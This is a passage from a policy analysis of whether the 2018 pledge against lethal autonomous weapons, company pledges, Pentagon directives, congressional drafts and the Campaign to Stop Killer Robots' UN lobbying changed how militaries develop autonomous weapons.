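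Most of the military business of Elon Musk's companies doesn't settle whether he kept the pledge. SpaceX was already a defence contractor, but it had concentrated on rockets and satellites. xAI's agreements with the Pentagon cover general-purpose models, and their known terms don't commit the company to building an autonomous weapon.

The drone-swarm contest that Google quit comes much closer. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) explained that when the contest opened in January 2026, the Pentagon asked for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for groups of drones. A month later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that SpaceX and xAI had entered.

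The contest starts with software and ends with real-world tests, and its later phases include acquiring and eventually engaging targets. According to The Decoder, the two Musk companies were reportedly collaborating on the whole project. They could have taken a smaller part, as OpenAI did when it joined through a partner and limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. OpenAI ruled out selecting targets, integrating weapons and operating the swarms.

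The software might not create an autonomous weapon. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to use plain language that "expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", Defense One (2026) reported. A commander might, for example, tell a swarm to destroy the trucks on a certain road before noon. Donovan's description fits software that picks the trucks for the drones to attack, with no person choosing the targets, but it also fits software that lists the trucks and leaves the choice to a person, who must approve each one.

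Musk could break the pledge even if his companies lost the contest, because the pledge covers development as well as use. He also has less of an excuse than an employee would, since he runs the companies and could have kept them out of the contest.

In September 2026 Musk took on a broader role. Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, and put Musk in charge of it with Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In the same speech Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Turse's *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* (2026) reported that the four-paragraph memo behind the study calls for the United States to "dominate" new ways of fighting centred on AI, autonomy and robotics, among other technologies.

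If Musk advises the Pentagon on which autonomous weapons to pursue, he is supporting their development by any ordinary definition. The 120-day study runs until late January 2027, and he could in theory use it to argue against letting machines choose whom to kill. Even so, given the contest and the study, it is hard to see how he is keeping a promise to stay out of this work.

### Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean

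DeepMind and all of its founders signed the pledge, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Two of the founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, were still at DeepMind when Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has put Gemini into an autonomous weapon.

Turner argues that staying at Google after the deal breaks the pledge anyway. The Pentagon wants AI for autonomous weapons, Google has given up its right to restrict how the Pentagon uses Gemini, and the signatories kept building Gemini. Turner rejects the defence that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

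This argument works better as a case about blame than as a reading of the pledge. If any contribution to a general-purpose product counts as support, then a signatory who designs computer chips or maintains cloud servers has probably broken the pledge too. Senior people are different because they can influence the contract, as Turner could answer, but the pledge only required signatories to stay out of autonomous weapons and didn't oblige them to stop their employer from selling to an army.

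Google's position is weaker than the pledge DeepMind signed. After the April deal, a spokesperson told Axios that Google was committed to a consensus against autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". That wording might allow drones to choose their own targets if an officer watches the swarm and can call it off. The pledge has no such exception, since its signatories agreed that the decision to take a life should "never be delegated to a machine".

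If anyone at DeepMind worked on Google's proposal for the drone-swarm contest, that work came closer to breaking the pledge than the Gemini deal did, because the proposed software was specifically for controlling drones. In Google's favour, it withdrew on 11 February, while Musk's companies were reportedly still competing five days later.

Dean headed research at Google's AI division when he signed, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*. AI Directory reported that in February 2026 he said his position had not changed since then. He stayed at Google for 100 days after the Pentagon deal, until the company announced on 5 August that he was leaving. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that he was founding a start-up with three colleagues.

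Turner criticised Dean for staying, then added a note to the essay saying that Dean had honoured the pledge by leaving. These views are hard to reconcile. If building Gemini after the deal was support for autonomous weapons, Dean had been breaking the pledge for 100 days, and leaving only ended the breach. If it wasn't, he could have stayed without breaking the pledge.

### Clearpath Robotics

Clearpath makes mobile robots, which a customer could weaponize more directly than DeepMind's research. When the company signed the pledge in 2018, its co-founder Ryan Gariepy called the spread of lethal autonomous weapons "a clear and present danger".

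The pledge allows signatories to sell armies unarmed robots for jobs such as carrying supplies, so a list of Clearpath's military customers wouldn't show whether it has kept its word. Clearpath made a second promise in 2022, which suggests that it still took the subject seriously. That is evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't show what its customers did.

### The robot makers' pledge of 2022

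Clearpath made its second promise in an open letter that it signed in October 2022 with five other robotics companies: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company. The companies were worried about people who had fitted makeshift weapons to robots that anyone could buy and publicised the results.

The companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review what customers intended to do with the robots "when possible", according to ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. Their promise went further than the 2018 pledge in one way, because it covered remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. But it applied only to the companies' own robots and software, and they said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

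Soldiers armed Unitree's robots anyway. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, collected several examples:

- In November 2023 US Marines tested a Unitree robot armed with a rocket launcher.
- In April 2025 a Chinese military video showed a robot dog firing an automatic rifle, with the logo of Unitree's Go2 model visible on its body.
- In July 2025 a college in Chongqing showed two armed Unitree dogs in a military training exercise. One carried a rifle and the other fired a rocket across an athletics field.

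Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. It also says it doesn't sell to China's military. Both statements could be true. It is unclear how the Chinese military got the robots in its footage, and the Marines didn't need Unitree's help to attach a rocket launcher.

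Unitree's promise to review its customers looks weaker. In December 2022, two months after the letter, North University of China stated in documents that it had bought Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". Kharon also found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence work. Unitree may never have seen the university's documents, but a careful review should have included asking a university known for weapons research why it wanted the robots.

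Unitree sells some robots for less than $3,000, while Boston Dynamics charges about $75,000 for its robot dog, Spot. A company that sells a few expensive machines can question every buyer much more easily than one that sells cheap robots on Amazon. The phrase "when possible" therefore left Unitree with the weakest obligation, even though its robots were the easiest to buy and arm.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies it believes are helping China's military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what people can say about its armed forces. A researcher at RAND, a US think tank, told Kharon that Unitree couldn't legally disclose what it knew about the military's use of its robots. Unitree might therefore be unable to publish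 evidence that it had kept its promise.

Armies that want armed robot dogs have another supplier in Ghost Robotics, an American company that didn't sign the letter and sells only to the US and allied governments. Weapons manufacturers have put guns on its robots, and its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not dictate how governments used them.

### Could the pledge work by stigma?

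The organisers hoped that a public promise by respected scientists would make autonomous weapons shameful to build, and they never planned to police the signatories. Max Tegmark, who announced the pledge, spoke of the need to "stigmatize and prevent" the abuse of AI. Yoshua Bengio gave the example of landmines. He thought treaties and public shaming had worked against them even though the United States never joined the ban. "American companies have stopped building land mines," he said (Common Dreams, 2018).

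If Bengio was right, the audit above misses the pledge's main effect. It can't detect an engineer who turned down a job at a drone company, or a start-up that never bid for a weapons contract because its founders would have been embarrassed.

The comparison with landmines has two problems. First, most countries had signed a treaty against landmines, and Bengio himself gave the treaties part of the credit. Second, a landmine manufacturer can't pretend to be making something else. But a general-purpose model or a cheap robot dog has many harmless uses, so its maker can sincerely disapprove of autonomous weapons while supplying parts for them.

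Some evidence suggests that the pledge gave people inside Google an argument to use. While preparing for a lunch with Dean in March, Turner reasoned that by signing the pledge, Dean had in a sense already agreed to quit over an unrestricted military deal, which Google went on to make. Dean had already signed the brief supporting Anthropic by the time of the lunch. He had publicly stood by the pledge in February, so it may have influenced that decision, but he had also spoken out on other political issues and might have signed the brief without it.

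Google's withdrawal from the drone contest and OpenAI's refusal to work on target selection also look like effects of stigma. Both companies were willing to sell the Pentagon general-purpose models for classified work, but not to work on software that would help drones choose targets. The stigma may not have come from the pledge, since both companies had employees who objected to military work, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had opposed these weapons for years.

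Shaming also needs people willing to do it, and two of the pledge's most famous signatories did little when they had the chance. In February 2026, days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner went to a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and asked Bengio and Stuart Russell to support the company publicly. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Russell agreed to try, and on stage he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". In a show of hands, the audience voted almost unanimously for the association to make a statement. But the association's leaders never held the members' poll they had promised, and Turner says neither Russell nor the association issued a statement.

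This is only Turner's account, and the association's interim director gave several reasons for not acting, including the short deadline. Neither scientist broke the pledge by staying quiet, because it doesn't require anyone to speak. Speaking out was also harder here than in the case Bengio had in mind in 2018, because shaming a weapons company carries little risk, while the Pentagon was threatening to ruin a company that had defied it. Still, if scientists of this stature won't publicly criticise a government that wants fewer limits on autonomous weapons, the stigma can't be very powerful.

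How many AI researchers the pledge kept out of military work is also hard to tell. By 27 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and about 250 signed Turner's petition to Dean. These people chose to sign, so the numbers don't show what share of their colleagues agreed. The letter concerned domestic surveillance and fully autonomous warfare, so someone could sign it and still be happy to build targeting support.

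The 2018 signatures have a similar weakness, because many signatories probably never intended to build weapons, and an academic body such as the Swedish AI Society gave up nothing by joining. A more useful test would be whether weapons companies found it harder to hire AI specialists after July 2018, compared with other employers who wanted the same people. Even if they did, it would be hard to credit the pledge alone, because the Google employees' revolt over Maven had made headlines only weeks earlier.

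## Did armed forces change their rules, spending or weapons?

Pentagon rules apply to every officer and supplier, unlike the 2018 pledge, which restrained only the people who signed it. The Pentagon has had a rule on autonomous weapons since 2012 and adopted AI principles in 2020. Protest may have influenced some of the wording, but there is little sign that it made the Pentagon give up a weapon or spend less. In 2026, a few months after the Anthropic dispute, senators drafted legal limits on military AI, so protest's most important effect on the rules may still be to come.

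### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published "Losing Humanity" and five months before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched. The directive can hardly be a response to either. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, later published a commentary on the revised text (*Noteworthy*, 2023).

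The main purpose of the original guidelines was to prevent accidents. According to FAS, a US science policy group, they were meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", for example through coding errors, lost communications or enemy hacking.

The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the usual nicknames for the three types:

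- Autonomous, or "human out of the loop": the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once somebody has activated it.
- Supervised, or "human on the loop": the weapon does the same, but an operator watches and can stop an attack.
- Semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop": the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch belong here.

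All three must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is weaker than it seems, because according to the primer, human judgment means broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. In an August 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks in one valley for an hour has arguably exercised human judgment, even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone hits them.

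The rules on testing and approval are more demanding. The Department of Defense's current *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and to stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

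The directive exempts many weapons from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by shooting at incoming objects. It doesn't apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover targeting support such as the Maven Smart System.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, so the public cannot tell whether it has rejected any.

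### The 2023 revision

The Campaign had been lobbying for almost ten years when the Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, so the revision is a fair test of its influence. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the Pentagon released the update because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also concludes that the revision clarified the policy rather than substantially changing it.

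The new text set up a working group to advise the senior reviewers and required AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI principles. Some of the other changes were administrative. For example, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out that one under secretary's post named in the old policy no longer existed.

Publicity about killer robots may have helped to bring about a clearer statement that the Pentagon is allowed to build them, which is not what campaigners wanted. This inference rests on an account in War on the Rocks by a former member of the office that rewrote the directive, who recalled that people had "widely misunderstood" the 2012 version. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed that the rules prohibited autonomous weapons. That confusion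 alone "made a refresh worthwhile". The war in Ukraine was another reason, because it had shown how useful AI-enabled weapons are when jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot.

The Pentagon's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also mentions the reissue timetable and a commitment to being "a transparent global leader" in responsible policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security problems. Both descriptions fit a directive that requires officials to review autonomous weapons but does not ban any.

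### Trump's order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this tied the directive to changing technology for the first time.

Nearly three weeks after the 3 September deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing review as current and treated its revision as a proposal. The Pentagon had therefore either missed the deadline or not publicised a new text. Even if the Pentagon doesn't publicise a change, a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report and explain it to the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

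Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, worried that a hasty rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would remove safeguards and cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

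However, Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a model can take longer than its maker needs to produce the next version. In 2022 Maven's team retrained its models overnight to recognise Russian tanks, and nobody could repeat a full weapons review every night. The directive requires a new senior review only when a modified weapon differs too much to be covered by the earlier approval. But even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, so officials may not know when a new review is due. Wood and Hamilton would keep the review but have legal and operational advisers work inside defence companies that ask for them, so that it runs alongside development.

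Analysts also disagree over definitions. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software and people that leads to a strike as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update. CSIS's approach could bring targeting support under the directive, which would matter more for programmes like Maven than anything in the 2023 revision.

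NSPM-11 also directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, and limits waivers to one year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum came three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, so this clause looks like a response to companies that set their own limits. If so, a supplier's refusal did change government rules, but the change makes companies more likely to lose contracts if they refuse in the future.

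### The Pentagon's AI principles

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. The defence secretary adopted five on 21 February 2020:

- Responsible: people use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
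- Traceable: staff understand how the AI works and can audit its data and design.
- Reliable: each system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon tests it for those uses.
- Governable: people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The evidence that the Maven protest prompted these principles is circumstantial. The board recommended them the year after Google's employees protested, and the Pentagon wanted Silicon Valley's help, so it had an obvious reason to reassure engineers. Schmidt was also well placed to know what had gone wrong at Google. But AI principles were already popular, and the Pentagon might have adopted them without any protest. Statements from board members about why they took up the subject would be better evidence than the timing.

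Even if the protest did shape the Pentagon's five principles, the employees did not get what they had asked for. The principles don't prohibit any weapon or use, and Google's work on Maven could have gone ahead under them. Google's own 2018 list, by contrast, named things the company would not build.

The Pentagon's AI principles were slow to take practical effect. In May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, issued a memo on putting them into practice. CSIS noted that the memo applied the principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term the Pentagon had not defined. In January 2023, almost three years after adopting the principles, the Pentagon instructed two of its offices, in the revised directive, to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". Without such requirements, engineers can't test whether a system is equitable.

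The principle requiring an off switch is probably the most useful, because testers can check for one. The Pentagon now buys general-purpose models on terms that allow "any lawful use", which is nearly the opposite of the explicit, well-defined uses the principles call for.

### The Political Declaration

The State Department tried to spread similar ideas abroad. On 9 November 2023 it issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding document on human oversight, reliability and accountability. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the total later passed 60.

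The campaign for a treaty may have helped bring about the declaration. The United States opposed a ban, and a voluntary document gave it something to offer governments that wanted action. The United States was the declaration's main sponsor and has the most military AI to restrain. But by July 2026 it had suspended its work on the declaration, Just Security reported, even though like-minded states had taken it up. Other governments can still follow it.

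### Did Congress respond to the Anthropic dispute?

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its main provisions:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it.
- The military must keep records of what a system targeted and why.
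- The senior review of autonomous weapons would become a legal requirement.
- A central register would track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI could not take part in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Liang attributes the Senate's recent interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including the pressure on Anthropic. The order of events fits this explanation, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February and senators introduced several bills on military AI in the weeks before the committee met. NSPM-11 can't have been the main cause, because Trump signed it only five days before the committee finished.

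But Congress was already legislating on autonomous weapons before the Anthropic dispute. The defence act for 2024 required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, the 2025 act required a yearly report on autonomous weapons until 2029, and the 2026 act required notice of any waiver. These provisions required only disclosure, whereas the new draft would regulate the weapons themselves. The dispute probably made that step easier.

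Although the draft requires controls on autonomous weapons, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and wanted a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. The committee gave the Pentagon's testing office a large role, even though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the text doesn't explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would look like. A person could have every control the draft requires the machine to have and still approve a target after looking at it for one second.

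The proposals may cover more than the directive does. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used AI decision-support software heavily to plan strikes on Iran, and that Congress now wanted some governance of it too (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

The bill still had to pass the full Congress, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Horowitz wasn't very worried about the Pentagon's rewrite, but he told NOTUS that a law on human decisions about force was "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

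### Did military AI spending dip after 2018?

Spending on military AI is much harder to track than spending on Star Wars. The Pentagon buys AI as parts of drones, software licences, cloud services and command systems, and the definition of AI varies between spending figures. Maven's budget is also classified.

Protest may have increased the secrecy around Maven. Kraus writes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, starting not long after the Google controversy. The timing suggests that officials wanted to avoid more publicity, though they would also have had ordinary security reasons once the software was supporting operations.

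In its latest budget request, the Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Both categories include spending on things other than AI. A command system includes radios and computers, and a remotely operated drone may have a human pilot and hardly any AI. The difference between these figures and the value of Google's contract therefore doesn't measure growth in AI spending.

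Even so, the two categories total $112.5 billion. At that annual rate, the Pentagon would spend as much every 47 minutes as Google earned from Maven in a year. The total is about a tenth of the $1,073 billion that the President requested in the main defence bill for 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Some of the $112.5 billion may come from other legislation, so the comparison with the bill is only one of size.

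Congress may not grant the full request, but it seems unlikely to refuse most of it. Even a cut as deep as the one Congress made to the 1991 Star Wars request would leave $72 billion. The Senate committee recommended an extra $92 billion for priorities that included munitions, drones and defences against drones.

None of this rules out a small dip in spending in 2018 or 2019. Google's share of Maven was so small that its loss would barely show even in well-kept accounts. A larger dip would have required many companies to avoid the Pentagon because of the Google protest, but attendance at the Pentagon's AI industry day tripled in the year of the protest.

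The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, fell well short of its target. The Pentagon expected to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, but the programme reportedly delivered hundreds, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. No evidence links the shortfall to protest, and the programme's reputation as a test bed was growing within the US military.

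### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere

The best-documented recent case is Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group that belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, says that people chose the targets. Once a drone had locked on to a target, it could keep tracking and strike it by itself, even if the Russians jammed its link to the operator.

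A drone like this isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target. The Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous, so it would not need the senior review. The drones still did something that once required a pilot, because a drone that needs its pilot until the last second is easy to stop with a jammer. Autonomy can therefore spread a long way through weapons that the strictest American rules don't cover.

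There is less evidence of weapons that choose their own targets in battle. According to Project Ploughshares, loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before they attack) that can identify and strike targets autonomously have appeared in battle, but this doesn't show whether anyone used that ability. Some weapons can operate with or without a human choosing the target, and observers may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a human did. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told The Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy," which suggests that Ukraine had not yet reached it.

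Senior US officials have also not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026. Katrina Manson's reporting suggests that it has at least tried. Kraus mentions a project to build armed, autonomous jet skis, in addition to the drone that selects targets at sea. China has tested drone swarms and worked on a large aircraft that can carry 100 autonomous drones.

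*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. So when campaigners called for a pre-emptive ban in 2013, armed forces already let machines choose some targets.

No government seems to have publicly cancelled an autonomous weapon because its citizens objected. Some states promised in the early UN talks not to pursue more autonomous systems, and about 30 countries have called for a ban. A country with no programme to give up can easily make such a promise. Project Ploughshares, which wants a treaty, concedes that few states are now prepared to prohibit weapons they increasingly see as the future of warfare.

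The Pentagon is reorganising itself to use more drones. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, its planners set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

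### Is a norm of human control forming?

Public objection could still matter if it created a norm, a standard that governments expect one another to follow even where no law compels them. There is some evidence of such a norm. Bruun and colleagues report that most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in the 2025 talks in Geneva. National policies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States requires appropriate human judgment and Britain requires "appropriate human oversight".

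Governments disagree about what the phrase commits them to. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argue that the laws of war already require human control and judgment. The United States considers them useful guidance but not a requirement of existing law. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether people would have to exercise control during design and deployment as well as use.

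Officials talk as if the public expected a person to be in charge. One told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is misleading, since the directive defines weapons that select targets without an operator and sets out how to get them approved, but the official evidently thought people worth reassuring. Campaigners can claim some credit for that expectation, because in 2013 they demanded that a human be kept "in-the-loop".

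The political scientist Ingvild Bode is more pessimistic, arguing that norms also develop from what armed forces do, often without public debate. For decades, the crews of air defence systems have supervised machines that react faster than people can think. As militaries came to treat this as normal, they lowered the standard for what counts as human control.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* uses the long history of such weapons to argue the opposite. If autonomous weapons have been around for decades, some of the alarm about them may be "phantom concerns rooted in misunderstandings about technology and military operations". That history is a good reason not to treat every autonomous weapon as a new danger. It is less reassuring about weapons that attack people in a city, because a system that shoots down missiles near a warship rarely has to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

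Bode's view fits recent practice better than the diplomatic language does. Maven's computers took over steps in targeting that people used to perform, and Ukraine automated the last part of its drone attacks because jamming left it little choice. After each change, a military could still say it was exercising appropriate human judgment, because the word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to shrink.

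An army would provide better evidence of a norm if it accepted a real disadvantage to keep a person involved, for example by giving that person enough time to reject a target during an attack. The records the Senate committee wants the military to keep could show whether this happens, if Congress passes the bill and someone outside the Pentagon can read them.

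## Did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots change UN negotiations?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots probably got the UN to take up autonomous weapons sooner, but after thirteen years there is still no treaty, and the talks planned for 2027 and 2028 may not produce one. The Campaign wanted a treaty that would bind every government that joined, unlike the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, which bind only the Pentagon and which it can rewrite. Many more governments want binding rules now than in 2018, but it is harder to tell how much the Campaign persuaded them.

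### How autonomous weapons reached Geneva

The Campaign launched in April 2013, and less than seven months later the CCW states agreed to hold a first meeting on autonomous weapons, which is very fast for disarmament diplomacy. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the states held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

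Others besides the Campaign were raising the alarm. That same spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". Global Issues' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025) quotes his warning that leaving people out of the decision "also risks taking humanity out of the loop". Heyns reported to governments in an official role, which no pressure group could do, and asked them for a moratorium, which is easier to accept than a ban. The Red Cross had discussed such weapons in a 2011 report on the laws of war. France also mattered because it chaired the CCW meeting in November 2013 and put forward the proposal that the other states accepted.

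With all these people interested, some UN body would probably have taken up autonomous weapons eventually. The best argument for the Campaign's influence is that earlier warnings had led to so little. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had raised the subject at the UN in 2010, and governments did little about it for three years. They acted within months once a coalition was lobbying them. Heyns's report came out during those months, so we can't separate its effect from the Campaign's, but together they very likely brought the talks forward by a year or more.

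### How many governments want binding rules?

The number of governments on the campaigners' side has grown a lot, but the published counts measure different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26, rising to 30 by 2020 | A ban, by the Campaign's count |
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving towards negotiations based on the expert group's draft |
| September 2026 | 76, of which 70 belong to the CCW | Negotiating legally binding rules |
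| November 2026 | 98 | A binding protocol, or being open to one, by the Campaign's count |

The counts in this table use different criteria, so they don't show that support for a ban has more than tripled. The 2018 list already defined support loosely, since it included China, which wanted to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. A state could be included in the later counts without supporting a complete ban, and the last count includes states that are merely "open" to a protocol.

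The Campaign has also moderated its demand. In 2013 it wanted a ban on all weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. By 2025 it favoured a "two-tier approach" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A government that wants to keep its automatic missile defences can support that much more easily than the original ban, so some of the growth in support probably came from the Campaign asking for less.

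Some governments did change their minds, though. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists the 42 states behind the 2025 statement, including France and Germany, which in 2017 had proposed only a non-binding political declaration. Support then rose to 76 states in a year. The two counts are fairly comparable because both cover states that were ready to negotiate, although the 2025 statement referred only to "an instrument" and the later count to binding rules.

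The Campaign was lobbying throughout that year, but governments had other reasons to declare a position. The UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross were calling for binding rules, and Farge mentions growing alarm over the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The expert group's mandate was also about to expire, which forced governments to decide what they wanted next. A foreign ministry that had put off the question for years might have declared its position in 2026 even without the lobbying.

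The Campaign's influence is easier to see in the words diplomats use. Article 36, a British group in the Campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and much of the later debate was about what it means and whether to require it. States have never agreed on the word "meaningful", but they now discuss autonomous weapons mainly in terms of human control, which is how the campaigners framed the problem.

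### What did the votes in New York measure?

The General Assembly votes are the most impressive numbers campaigners cite. The First Committee usually votes around the start of November, and the full Assembly confirms the result in December. The committee results below come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) and the Campaign's reports of the next two votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the full Assembly's 2023 and 2024 figures, and the UN's record gives the 2025 figure.

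| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | – |

Small changes in these totals are almost no evidence that governments changed their positions. In 2023 the resolution lost 12 votes between November and December, and 12 governments are unlikely to have changed their minds in a few weeks. In 2024 it gained five, because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes in the Assembly after not doing so in the committee. Small delegations sometimes miss votes, so the rise from 156 in November 2025 to 163 in October 2026 could easily be due to attendance.

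A yes vote also doesn't commit a government to a treaty. In its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations" but only noted the secretary-general's call for a binding instrument. A government could vote yes and then oppose a treaty in Geneva, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024.

The text is mild because some governments wanted a mild text. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that certain states had kept the Assembly from ordering negotiations that year and had confined formal work to the CCW, at least for the time being. The 2025 resolution did not even arrange another round of informal consultations in New York, although 96 states had attended the one in May. Austria and the other sponsors seem to have chosen a text that nearly everyone could support over one that would start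 negotiations.
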